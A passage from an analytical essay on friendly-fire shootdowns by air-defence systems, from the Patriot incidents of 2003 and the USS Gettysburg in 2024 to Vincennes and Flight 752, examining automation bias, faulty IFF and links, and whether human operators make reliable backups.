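An Army board of inquiry recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director. According to Hawley, the board concluded that there was enough evidence after the launch to terminate the engagement. This view is defensible, because a supervisor who never considers aborting a missile provides no backup after launch, and ghost tracks were common enough to make a missile track suspect.

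Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted. He calls the finding an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. The director had not meant to fire, and the Army had taught its crews to trust the system. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

Hawley has the stronger case on the public evidence. A director who did not realise that the order would launch a missile had little reason to prepare to abort one, and the second battery's report made the threat look more real. The board's reports are classified, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence it considered sufficient. A fairer test would be to show other crews the same screens, without telling them the outcome, and count how many aborted. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation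 seems not to have been followed.

The Army board blamed the director, but it also criticised the "fascination with and blind faith in technology" among Patriot's developers and users, and said the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence, asked Hawley's laboratory how operators could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team traced the problem to decisions made long before the war, when designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators without working out whether people could do it.

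A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's automatic classification could mislabel tracks. Hawley recounts that software upgrades did not fully correct the problem and that operator training and procedures did not address it. The Army assumed that operators, as the human backup, would compensate for the errors, but it never tested whether they could.

Crews also trusted the system more than its record justified. After its apparent success against Scuds in 1991, Patriot units learned to engage early and to trust the system without question. The British Board described the training in almost the same words, but the two countries' investigators shared information, so their accounts are not fully independent.

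The all-or-none automatic mode made this trust more dangerous, because commanders who wanted a second look had to improvise one with the launchers.

Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. By his own account, a senior technical investigator read it after the shootdowns and said it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley makes the more modest claim that specialists can predict the kinds of error well, but not their number or timing.

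Other evidence shows that the Army had warning. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon operational testing, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests in the early 1990s had already found communications problems in identifying friend or foe.

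The Defense Science Board agreed with much of Hawley's diagnosis. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also found that air-defence systems shared much less information than planners assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Board called for repairing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control over engagements.

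### Whether better crews would have helped

Ding puts the main blame on how the Pentagon buys software. Patriot's contractor, Raytheon, developed upgrades in a fixed sequence from requirements to testing, so operators' feedback came when the design was already hard to change. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have reduced the risk much, because the IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the system.

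This argument fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. The British Board thought that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and a crew can wait without extra information if its training and rules allow it. Ding also suggests that developers would have struggled to foresee the ghost tracks. But false targets from interference in 1991 had already shown that the radar was vulnerable, even if the sources of interference were different.

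Later tests suggest that neither new software nor minor changes to training were enough. After the war, the Army tested an upgrade meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that simulated friendly-fire incidents and the conditions behind them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were "still all-too-frequent". The crews had also not met their training goals before the test, so the Army could not tell from it how well the new software would work with properly prepared operators.

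The same test included a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser. Its crew would take over the decision to fire from the two people in a battery's control van. The new post was meant to give its crew a better view of the airspace, but this would help only if they could still decide in time.

### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

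Hawley counts two friendly aircraft in 11 US engagements, or 18%, while Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. Ding's count includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire.

With only 11 engagements, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 2% to 52%, even if the engagements were independent and the risk was constant. Neither condition clearly holds, because the engagements all took place in one short campaign and commanders changed their procedures after the first shootdown.

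The percentage also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the percentage would have been about 2%, but friendly pilots would have been no safer. The two losses amount to about one in 20,000 of all 41,000 coalition flights. That figure is closer to the risk a pilot faced, but it averages flights that passed near a Patriot with flights that did not.

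### Taking away the authority to fire

After the second shootdown, the Air Force began requiring batteries to get its permission before firing, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

The rule would probably have saved the Tornado. The crew would have had to ask someone with a wider view of the airspace for permission, and could not have fired if the radio relay was too slow. The rule might not have saved the F/A-18, because the tactical director did not think of readying the launchers as firing and so might not have asked for permission.

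This takes time. Bertuccelli estimates that a crew's own steps could use up between a fifth and more than half of an Al Samoud missile's flight. The request to the Air Force and the interceptor's flight had to fit into the remaining time, and some batteries had poor communications even with their own battalion. The coalition also wanted to intercept missiles at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads, which left even less time.

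The Defense Science Board proposed giving the battery's own operators more control, which required new software, displays and training. These changes take longer to introduce than a ban on firing, but they do not require crews to make a request outside the battery for every engagement. That difference would matter more in the future wars the board expected, when Patriot crews would have to defend against missiles and aircraft at the same time.

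## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

The USS Gettysburg is a Navy cruiser. Its crew watches the sensors and controls the weapons from a combat information centre, the kind of room on which the Army modelled its new Patriot command post. On 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the crew mistook two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the second narrowly missed the other.

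The jets came from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which the Gettysburg was protecting from the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. The Gettysburg's captain decided to shoot, whereas in the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, by Hawley's account, nobody meant to fire.

The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion in the strike group (the carrier and the ships and aircraft that operate with it). The summary does not mention equipment, but passages of the investigation that journalists have quoted describe faults in almost every system that could have identified the jets.

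### The night of the shootdown

Air Force Times gives the fullest timeline, apparently in Zulu (Greenwich) time, which is three hours behind local time in the Red Sea. The table adds events from The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

| Time on 21 December (Zulu) | Event |
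|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The strike group launches its attack on Houthi targets in Yemen |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond earlier than expected with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders switch some strike jets to air defence |
| Before 23:25 | The jets head back to the carrier while the Gettysburg changes its watch and lands a helicopter. Two of the jets appear on its screens as "unknown" |
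| 23:25 to 23:26 | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each of the two jets. It targets a third jet but does not fire |
| 23:25 | A lawyer on the strike group's staff sees friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile. A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| Until almost 23:30 | The officer in charge of the staff's watch gives no order to stop |

On this timeline the ship fired at about 2.25 a.m. local time, although TWZ puts the first shot shortly before 2 a.m.

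The first jet was a tanker coming in to land. Its crew watched the missile climb and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone they had been looking for. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and a second launch. Their pilot lit the afterburners, and the second missile passed one to two aircraft lengths behind them.

Accounts differ on why the missile missed. The aircrew saw its rocket motor burn out, which could explain why it failed to catch an accelerating jet. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile deactivated before impact, and Fox News reported soon after the incident that the Navy was examining whether the Gettysburg had switched off the missile's guidance. If someone aboard did switch it off, that was the only successful human takeover that night.

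### How each layer missed the error

The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but its own account of the night includes several.

IFF was the most direct way to recognise the jets, and it had been failing intermittently for weeks. Watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, told investigators that some replies on the screen were out of date. They also said that replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode, sometimes failed to appear, and that others did not match the tracks from CEC, the Navy's shared sensor network.

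The sailors on watch when the ship fired did not know that the IFF was faulty. They had only just taken over, The Washington Times reports. Others aboard had seen the faults many times, but these sailors had no reason to discount a missing IFF reply. A warning from the previous watch could have corrected this.

Link 16 should have displayed the jets' own reports of their position and identity, known as PPLI messages. The three-hour outage had ended more than two hours before the shots, so it cannot be the whole explanation. But investigators found that the link had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks and listed a PPLI fault among the ship's defects. Business Insider reported that early in the deployment the Navy had found serious degradation in the system the Gettysburg uses to work with other units, including its identification and track-reporting functions.

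An intermittent link can mislead a crew more than one that stays down. When the link returns, operators may assume that every friendly aircraft appears on the screen labeled as friendly, and so suspect any aircraft without that label. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both the link and the IFF were working.

CEC could have supplied an identity from another unit's sensors. TWZ quotes the investigators' list of defective systems, which includes "CDEC", probably a misprint for CEC. The published passages include no explanation of the defect.

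The crew had also reduced coverage from the ship's main radar, the SPY-1, to protect the helicopter as it landed. Full coverage returned only shortly before the shots. When a radar finds a jet again after a gap, the software may start a new track, and operators lose the history showing where the jet came from. A jet that suddenly appears nearby can also resemble a missile just coming over the horizon. The E-2D radar aircraft overhead could have filled the gap, but its radar was malfunctioning too.

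Nothing published suggests that the helicopter landing and the E-2D's fault had a common cause. The ship could still have reduced the overlap, if fuel and the threat allowed, by landing its helicopter and changing its watch before the jets were due back or after they had landed.

The watch team needed to know when the jets were coming. The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, and its team did not understand their timing or the plan for the aircraft's return. The air wing's briefing on air defence had not reached every unit. When commanders reassigned strike jets to air defence, the Gettysburg's captain was surprised and called his superiors to raise concerns. Later, observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

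Such a belief can outweigh strong evidence. Suppose the crew thought there was only one chance in 1,000 that an unknown track was a friendly jet. In the earlier example, a valid IFF answer was 980 times as likely from a friend as from an enemy, so it would have raised the odds of a friend only to about 50-50.

The team was under strain. The strike group had just carried out its first strike on the Houthis and spent several hours defending itself, according to Fabey in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*. Investigators thought physiological and psychological factors may have reduced the team's understanding of events, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

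The admiral's staff on the carrier were the last layer of oversight. The Gettysburg directed air defence for the whole group under an arrangement called command by negation. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three cruisers of this type, explains that the admiral's staff watch the battle and can overrule any subordinate commander, but those commanders do not have to wait for approval. The staff's role resembles supervising a weapon in automatic mode. Investigators found that the admiral should have stepped in to stop the second shot.

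### Forceful backup

Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up when someone is about to make a mistake and persisting until that person responds. Investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" but did not provide this backup.

The published passages identify few of the people who had that information. The staff lawyer noticed the friendly symbols at 23:25, when the ship was already firing. The aircrew knew they were friendly, but the cruiser and the carrier had given them conflicting information, and some radio messages during their return had gone unacknowledged.

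Eyer describes three earlier chances to stop the engagement, and only he gives these details. One operator on the Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the crew reduced the radar coverage. When the radar detected the jet again after the helicopter landing, the ship's team identified it as a "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming hostile missile. Eyer asks why the operator who had seen the reply did not intervene, but has no explanation.

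A second operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. The report got stuck in the ship's computer system, a fault that Eyer says the Navy's engineers had known about since 2021. On the carrier, a woman said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but she was not persistent or forceful enough to get through the noise.

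If Eyer is right, two people sent a correct identification and neither made sure the captain received it. The radio caller should have repeated the call until someone on the cruiser answered. The push-button report needed an on-screen acknowledgement, so that the operator would know to speak up if none appeared. These changes are simpler than repairing the sensors, and they would also help when the sensors fail for a new reason.

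People may hesitate to contradict a captain they have rarely worked with. The Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. A strike group official told investigators that this left no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

Trust in the equipment also discouraged questions. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, investigators found that people at several levels had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is a form of automation bias, and it is easier to understand in sailors who did not know about the faults than in those who did.

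### Five minutes without a ceasefire order

The battle watch captain, an officer on the carrier, represented the admiral that night and had the authority to stop the Gettysburg's engagements. After the first report of an engagement at 23:25, this officer did not cancel an engagement or order the ship to hold or cease fire "for almost five minutes". The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "bittersweet", but commanders saw what was happening too late to prevent the loss.

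The Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so most of the five-minute delay made no difference to the two jets it fired on. An immediate order might have stopped the second launch, and "hold fire" might have stopped a missile already in the air. After that, the delay mattered mainly to the third jet. The public accounts do not explain why the cruiser targeted that jet but did not fire.

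TWZ reports that other people's calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The published passages do not show who made these calls or whether the captain heard any of them.

A ceasefire would have been risky. The strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, and more drones were reported in the air, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. But the battle watch captain could have cancelled the engagement of a single track and left the cruiser free to fire at everything else. Even if that track had been a real missile, the order would have exposed the group only to that missile.

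### Whether the captain was wrong to fire

Investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given the "totality of information available" to the captain, and that it was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him.

These findings are consistent only if "available" means everything the ship's crew and systems could have given the captain. He may have known much less. If the valid IFF response and the radio warning never reached him, the shot may have seemed sensible to him. Eyer notes that, with the group under attack, the ships had orders to destroy anything not positively identified as friendly.

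The investigation's case against the captain is stronger for his conduct in the weeks before the shot. It found that he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew's proficiency. This finding is less open to hindsight bias than the Army board's criticism of the Patriot tactical director, because sailors had seen the IFF fail repeatedly before anyone fired. A captain who knew of those failures could have required a voice check before any shot at an aircraft near the carrier.

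Investigators put only part of the blame on him, finding that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group from the state of its equipment and the proficiency of its crews.

The captain, Justin Hodges, left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times reports that he left at the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the redacted report does not show whether the Navy dismissed him for cause.

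### Eyer's account of the software

Eyer published his account in February 2025, ten months before the Navy released its investigation. He also holds the ship partly responsible but puts more weight on software faults that the Navy had not disclosed to the crew. He is the only source for the details in the last column of the table.

| Subject | Navy investigation and officials, as reported | Eyer |
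|---|---|---|
| IFF | It failed intermittently | Some Mode 5 messages got stuck in the ship's software |
| Link 16 | It was degraded and had a PPLI fault | The jet was reportedly not transmitting on the link, and PPLI messages also tended to get stuck |
| CEC | IFF replies did not match its tracks | It was down, and the ship had not reported this |
| Software | The IFF fault affected ships across the fleet | The Navy delivered a rushed program without telling the crew about three relevant faults |
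| Readiness | The group had too little joint training, and watchstanders lacked proficiency | The Navy certified the ship despite a performance that would once have failed |

The program Eyer describes is the Command and Decision subsystem of Aegis, the system that connects the ship's sensors to its weapons. By his account, the three faults affected PPLI messages, Mode 5 replies and electronic-warfare reports. These should have been three separate ways to recognise the jet. If all of them passed through the same faulty program, the ship had a common-mode failure.

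The same program could also have disabled the last safeguard. Eyer explains that Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before any missile launch and blocks the launch if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. If the reply was stuck in the software, Aegis would not have blocked the launch, and the crew may have taken that as further evidence that the target was hostile.

Eyer relies on unnamed sources who knew about parts of the event. The later findings support much of his account, including the problems with IFF and Link 16, the radar reduction and the staff's failure to intervene. This makes him a credible source, but the details that only he has reported remain unconfirmed.

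Eyer goes too far in calling the engagement "inevitable". In the same article he writes that it might not have happened if the crew had followed its own procedures, and that a firm spoken report could have prevented it. The Navy's conclusion that people could have prevented the shootdown is more convincing, because a voice call does not depend on the Aegis software. But a crew can hardly allow for a fault it doesn't know about. Eyer says the Navy's engineering command decides which faults are serious enough to repair before delivery, and that ships never learn about the others. A short list of known faults, with the symptoms an operator would see, would let crews make their own checks while they wait for a repair.

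### Faults across the fleet

Navy officials confirmed in December 2025 that the IFF problem also affected ships other than the Gettysburg. A senior officer called it "across the board" and told reporters that the Navy had worked with its contractors to fix the software. More than 30 surface warships had taken part in sustained combat, and the Navy had found other risky faults in Aegis software.

By then the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, slightly less than the roughly $60 million price of the lost jet. It had also begun 15 training initiatives. The officer said the software work was still under way.

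The shootdown happened despite the Gettysburg's new equipment. According to TWZ, the ship was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation that included its air-defence systems.

The Navy now repairs such software faster. Military Embedded Systems reports that Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who heads the office responsible for ships' combat systems, said in 2026 that improvements were reaching deployed ships more quickly than ever. Two Navy Department leaders write in Breaking Defense's *Updating Navy warships at the speed of software* that combat systems can now receive updates over the air at sea. Faster updates shorten the time a known fault stays aboard, but crews will need clear notice of what each update changes, since the software may behave differently from week to week.

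There is little public evidence on how well the repaired systems identify friendly aircraft in combat, and the shortened test on the Chosin in March 2025 did not settle the question.

### What the redactions hide

The Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of the four the Navy released on the Truman's deployment. The Navy removed names, many of the conclusions and any punishments. A senior officer said the Navy had held people accountable but he did not "feel an obligation to publish those results to the world". Kirk Lippold, a former commander of the destroyer USS Cole, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers need to see the root causes and who was held responsible.

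Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended giving the report to dozens of Navy units, so crews may learn more from it than outsiders can. The public still does not know exactly which software faults affected the Gettysburg that night, or whether its crew disabled the second missile. The published accounts also do not give the time between the crew labelling the first jet a missile and the launch. Without it, outsiders cannot check the finding that watchstanders had enough time to prevent the shot.

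## Shootdowns in which the operators made the error

The Patriot and Gettysburg crews acted partly on false or missing data from their equipment. In four other shootdowns, people appear to have misread, misdirected or ignored equipment that was largely working, which makes these cases a harder test of the assumption that a person is the safer backup. The evidence for the four cases ranges from second-by-second recordings to anonymous briefings.

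### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser like the Gettysburg, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military jets also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team could compare the crew's reports with the ship's data tapes.

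| | Ship's recorded data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF | Only Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Also a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The F-14 label came from a matching error. As the airliner took off, the identification operator selected it on a separate IFF console and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the area from which the console accepted replies stayed over the airport. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground probably sent the Mode II reply. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen.

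According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the flight schedule for an airliner but found no match, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the flight was late. Another crew member called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge it.

Altitude reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A petty officer then began reporting, wrongly, that it was descending, and 20 to 30 seconds later Rogers decided to fire. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had passed on the reports without checking them, although a console directly in front of him would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser told investigators that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

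Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer's error was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of an attack unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. Fogarty thought the petty officer might also have confused the falling range with the altitude.

Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* gives a different explanation. The ship first numbered the airliner's track 4474, and the network then changed it to 4131. In this account, Rogers asked about 4474 and got accurate information about another aircraft, a US Navy jet descending at 450 knots. This is a weak source, but the official timeline partly supports it. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly selected 4474 and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed that the crew wrongly reported for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the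 number 4131, but Rogers could still have asked about the old number. If this explanation is right, the software's reuse of a number contributed to the mistake.

The crew also treated the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility, although silence, like a missing IFF reply, was weak evidence of it. The ship sent repeated warnings on a military and a civil emergency frequency, some addressed to an "Iranian F-14". Fogarty concluded that the airliner's pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civil frequency.

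About 18 nautical miles away, the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same airliner. Two of its crew recalled judging it to be a civil flight carrying pilgrims, and its captain decided that it was no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and, unlike Rogers, he was not fighting gunboats. Still, the crew's judgment shows that people could identify the airliner correctly at the time. The published report does not indicate that anyone on the Sides shared this assessment with the Vincennes.

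### Whether Aegis would have done better alone

Fogarty found that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the ship's system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the case as one in which a bias against automation caused harm. Algorithm aversion, which researchers have measured in experiments, fits only loosely, because the adviser trusted his colleagues and never looked at the display, so he did not reject what it showed.

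Two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have been "unidentified assumed hostile", flying towards the ship from a military airfield and ignoring warnings.

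Crowe's argument also limits the case for automation. Aegis could measure the aircraft's height but not determine its type, so a fully automatic system would have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft. A rule to fire at any that came within 10 nautical miles and ignored warnings would also have destroyed the airliner. A rule to spare any that was climbing in a civil airway and sending a Mode III code would have saved it, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the same airways and codes, so an attacker could have exploited that rule.

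The case for automating the display is stronger, because the proposed changes address known errors and leave the decision to the captain. The large screens Rogers used could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe wanted designers to consider adding "ascending" or "descending" to them. Fogarty wanted the IFF console's search area to follow the selected track.

Rogers also gave the airliner a little more time. He had announced that he would fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until about 10, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. By the time he decided to fire, he had known of the possible threat for 3 minutes and 40 seconds, far longer than the 30 seconds assumed in the earlier example. That was enough time for someone to read the aircraft's altitude from a console, but Rogers was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and the officer he relied on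 did not check it.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard. The unit used a Tor-M1, a short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle. Iran had attacked US forces in Iraq with ballistic missiles about four hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it kept the airspace over Tehran open.

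Iran's accident investigators, in their *Factual Report- PS752 Accident investigation* (2020), traced the first error to the vehicle's direction reference, which was off by 107 degrees. Their final report put the error at 105 degrees and attributed it to human error. The radar detected the airliner, but the screen showed it at the wrong bearing, 250 degrees, and on the wrong course, 52 degrees. Subtracting the 107-degree error gives a bearing of 143 degrees and a course of 305 degrees. The operator therefore saw something approaching from the west-southwest, the direction of Iraq, when the airliner was flying northwest from Tehran's international airport.

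The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) sets out the sequence, mostly from Iran's own reports:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the aircraft and probably takes it for a cruise missile |
| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report it, but the message does not reach the coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile without approval |
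| 06:15:09 | The operator fires the second |

An Iranian general said that the operator had 10 seconds to decide, but on this timeline 43 seconds passed between detection and the first launch. Iran's rules required the operator to get approval from the centre, so without a reply the operator should have held fire. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval, but could not confirm that the operator had tried to call the centre.

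The Canadian team rejected Iran's focus on one operator. Four other airliners had left the same airport since the unit's reported move at 04:54, and each would have appeared in the wrong place. If the operator had asked the centre about them, as the rules required, the centre should have noticed the error. Iran says the unit was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, which would explain why nobody noticed. The team thought it unlikely that the unit was on standby during such a high alert.

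*Command and Control Failures*, a section of the Canadian report, notes that a civil-military coordination centre had Flight 752's details and civilian radar data, which may have been enough to identify the flight. Iran has not shown whether anyone passed this information to the missile unit.

A simple automatic check could have corrected the Tor's direction reference by comparing the vehicle's heading with a second compass or the tracks of known airliners, whereas letting the Tor fire automatically would have left the error in place. An electronic lock could also have blocked any launch the centre had not approved. But a lock would leave a unit defenceless if it lost contact with the centre during a real attack, so it suits a launcher beside an open airport better than one at the front.

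Iran controlled the witnesses and the crash site, where workers cleared wreckage with bulldozers before foreign investigators could examine it properly. The Canadian team had intelligence but no access to either, and its government was seeking reparations for the victims. Canada's technical evidence was consistent with a misaligned radar, so that part of Iran's account is more credible than its claims about the call and the standby period.

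### The helicopter near Budgam, 2019

On 27 February 2019, while Indian and Pakistani jets were fighting about 100 km away, an Indian Air Force missile unit shot down one of the air force's own Mi-17 helicopters near Budgam in Kashmir. Six air force personnel and a civilian on the ground died. The full inquiry is not public, so the details come from Indian newspapers, which mostly cite unnamed officials.

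The crew of the Spyder, an Israeli-made missile system, thought the helicopter might be a drone. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, the air force's automated command network had not marked it as hostile. The helicopter's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was off. ThePrint describes this as normal practice at Srinagar air base. The Tribune's *5 IAF men guilty in Budgam copter crash* reports that it broke procedure, so the breach was routine if both accounts are right.

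Air traffic controllers had called the helicopter back to Srinagar when the air battle escalated. The Tribune reports that the inquiry considered this a lapse, because the controllers should have sent it to a safer area. They knew that a friendly helicopter was in the air, but the people who fired either did not receive this information or did not use it.

A rule that the Spyder could fire only at tracks the network had marked hostile would have saved the helicopter, but it would also have protected any Pakistani drone that the network missed. The network was mainly used to detect aircraft coming from Pakistan, and the lack of a hostile label did not prove that a track was friendly. Full automation might have done no better than the crew, since software could also mistake a slow aircraft with its IFF off for a drone. Sharing the controllers' information with the missile crew would have been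 a more direct remedy.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15Es during Iranian air attacks. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". Many readers would take this to mean missiles fired from the ground.

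A later Wall Street Journal report, cited by Ryan in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter may have fired three missiles as Iranian drones were entering the country. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, calls the single-jet claim uncorroborated. The Iranian pilots say their low-level raid on a US base caused the confusion, but they had an obvious reason to claim credit.

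Military investigators do not appear to have published any findings by early December. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the US Congressional Research Service lists all three jets as friendly-fire losses. The listing supports the basic account but does not explain the mistake. The public does not know whether the F-15Es' IFF was working, what the Kuwaiti pilot's displays showed or whether a controller ordered the shots.

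It is therefore too early to say whether more automation would have helped. A lock that blocked a launch after a valid IFF reply could have protected the jets, but only if both sides' equipment was working and compatible. If one pilot did fire all three missiles, the three errors were probably linked. A single false belief about the group could explain all three, and one radio call before the first shot might have saved every jet.

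Central Command's preliminary finding is that a US aircraft wrongly targeted a US F-16 on 4 December (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot ejected and survived. It is unclear whether a weapon hit the jet.

### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports can show how a human backup failed, but not how often one succeeds, so they are not enough to tell a good backup from a poor one. Suppose a system wrongly selects 100 friendly aircraft and operators stop 95 of the engagements. Investigators would then examine five shootdowns and find that the operator failed in every one. If operators stopped only 50, investigators would examine 50 shootdowns and again find a human failure in every one.

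Militaries rarely publish how often a crew came close to firing and stopped, or the total number of engagements. Fogarty's report doesn't give the number of near-firings either, but it includes a related count. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and only two of those aircraft were airliners. The correct judgement aboard the Sides is on record only because another ship fired.

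Recordings are essential because witnesses can agree on something false. Several Vincennes crew members remembered the aircraft descending. One recalled it at 7,800 feet and 6 nautical miles away, but the tapes showed that it passed that height while falling, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Before the investigation ended, officials publicly described a fast, descending aircraft with an F-14's signals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End*. Such errors are a reason to be cautious about early accounts of the Kuwait shootdowns. Even the Vincennes tapes had gaps, and investigators could not reconstruct what Rogers and his senior officers did at their consoles.

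The organisation that investigates a shootdown often has a stake in the findings. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared the shootdown would discredit Aegis, until leaked findings blamed the crew. The published report found that Aegis had performed excellently, cleared the crew of negligence and held Iran partly responsible. The tapes strongly support the finding that the recorded data were accurate, but they cannot show that the screens and consoles were well designed. The report's own recommendations suggest that the screens and consoles needed work.

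The choice of whom to blame also affected the explanation in the other inquiries. Iran focused on the missile operator, while Canada also blamed the commanders and officials who had kept the airspace open. ThePrint reported that India's inquiry called the Budgam shootdown a "system failure" but found two officers to blame. A finding of "operator error" can therefore depend as much on where investigators stopped looking as on what happened.

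Fogarty listed 16 considerations behind Rogers's decision, including recent F-14 flights, warnings of an attack that weekend and the unanswered radio calls. Readers who know that the aircraft was an airliner naturally concentrate on the altitude and the IFF code. Rogers had to weigh all 16 during a gun battle, which makes his decision easier to understand but does not excuse the adviser's failure to check the altitude.

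Armed forces could reduce these gaps by recording engagements that crews cancel as well as those that end in a shootdown. The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the draft US Senate bill would be a start, if crews could report almost firing at the wrong target without risking punishment.

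## Experiments on people who supervise automated aids

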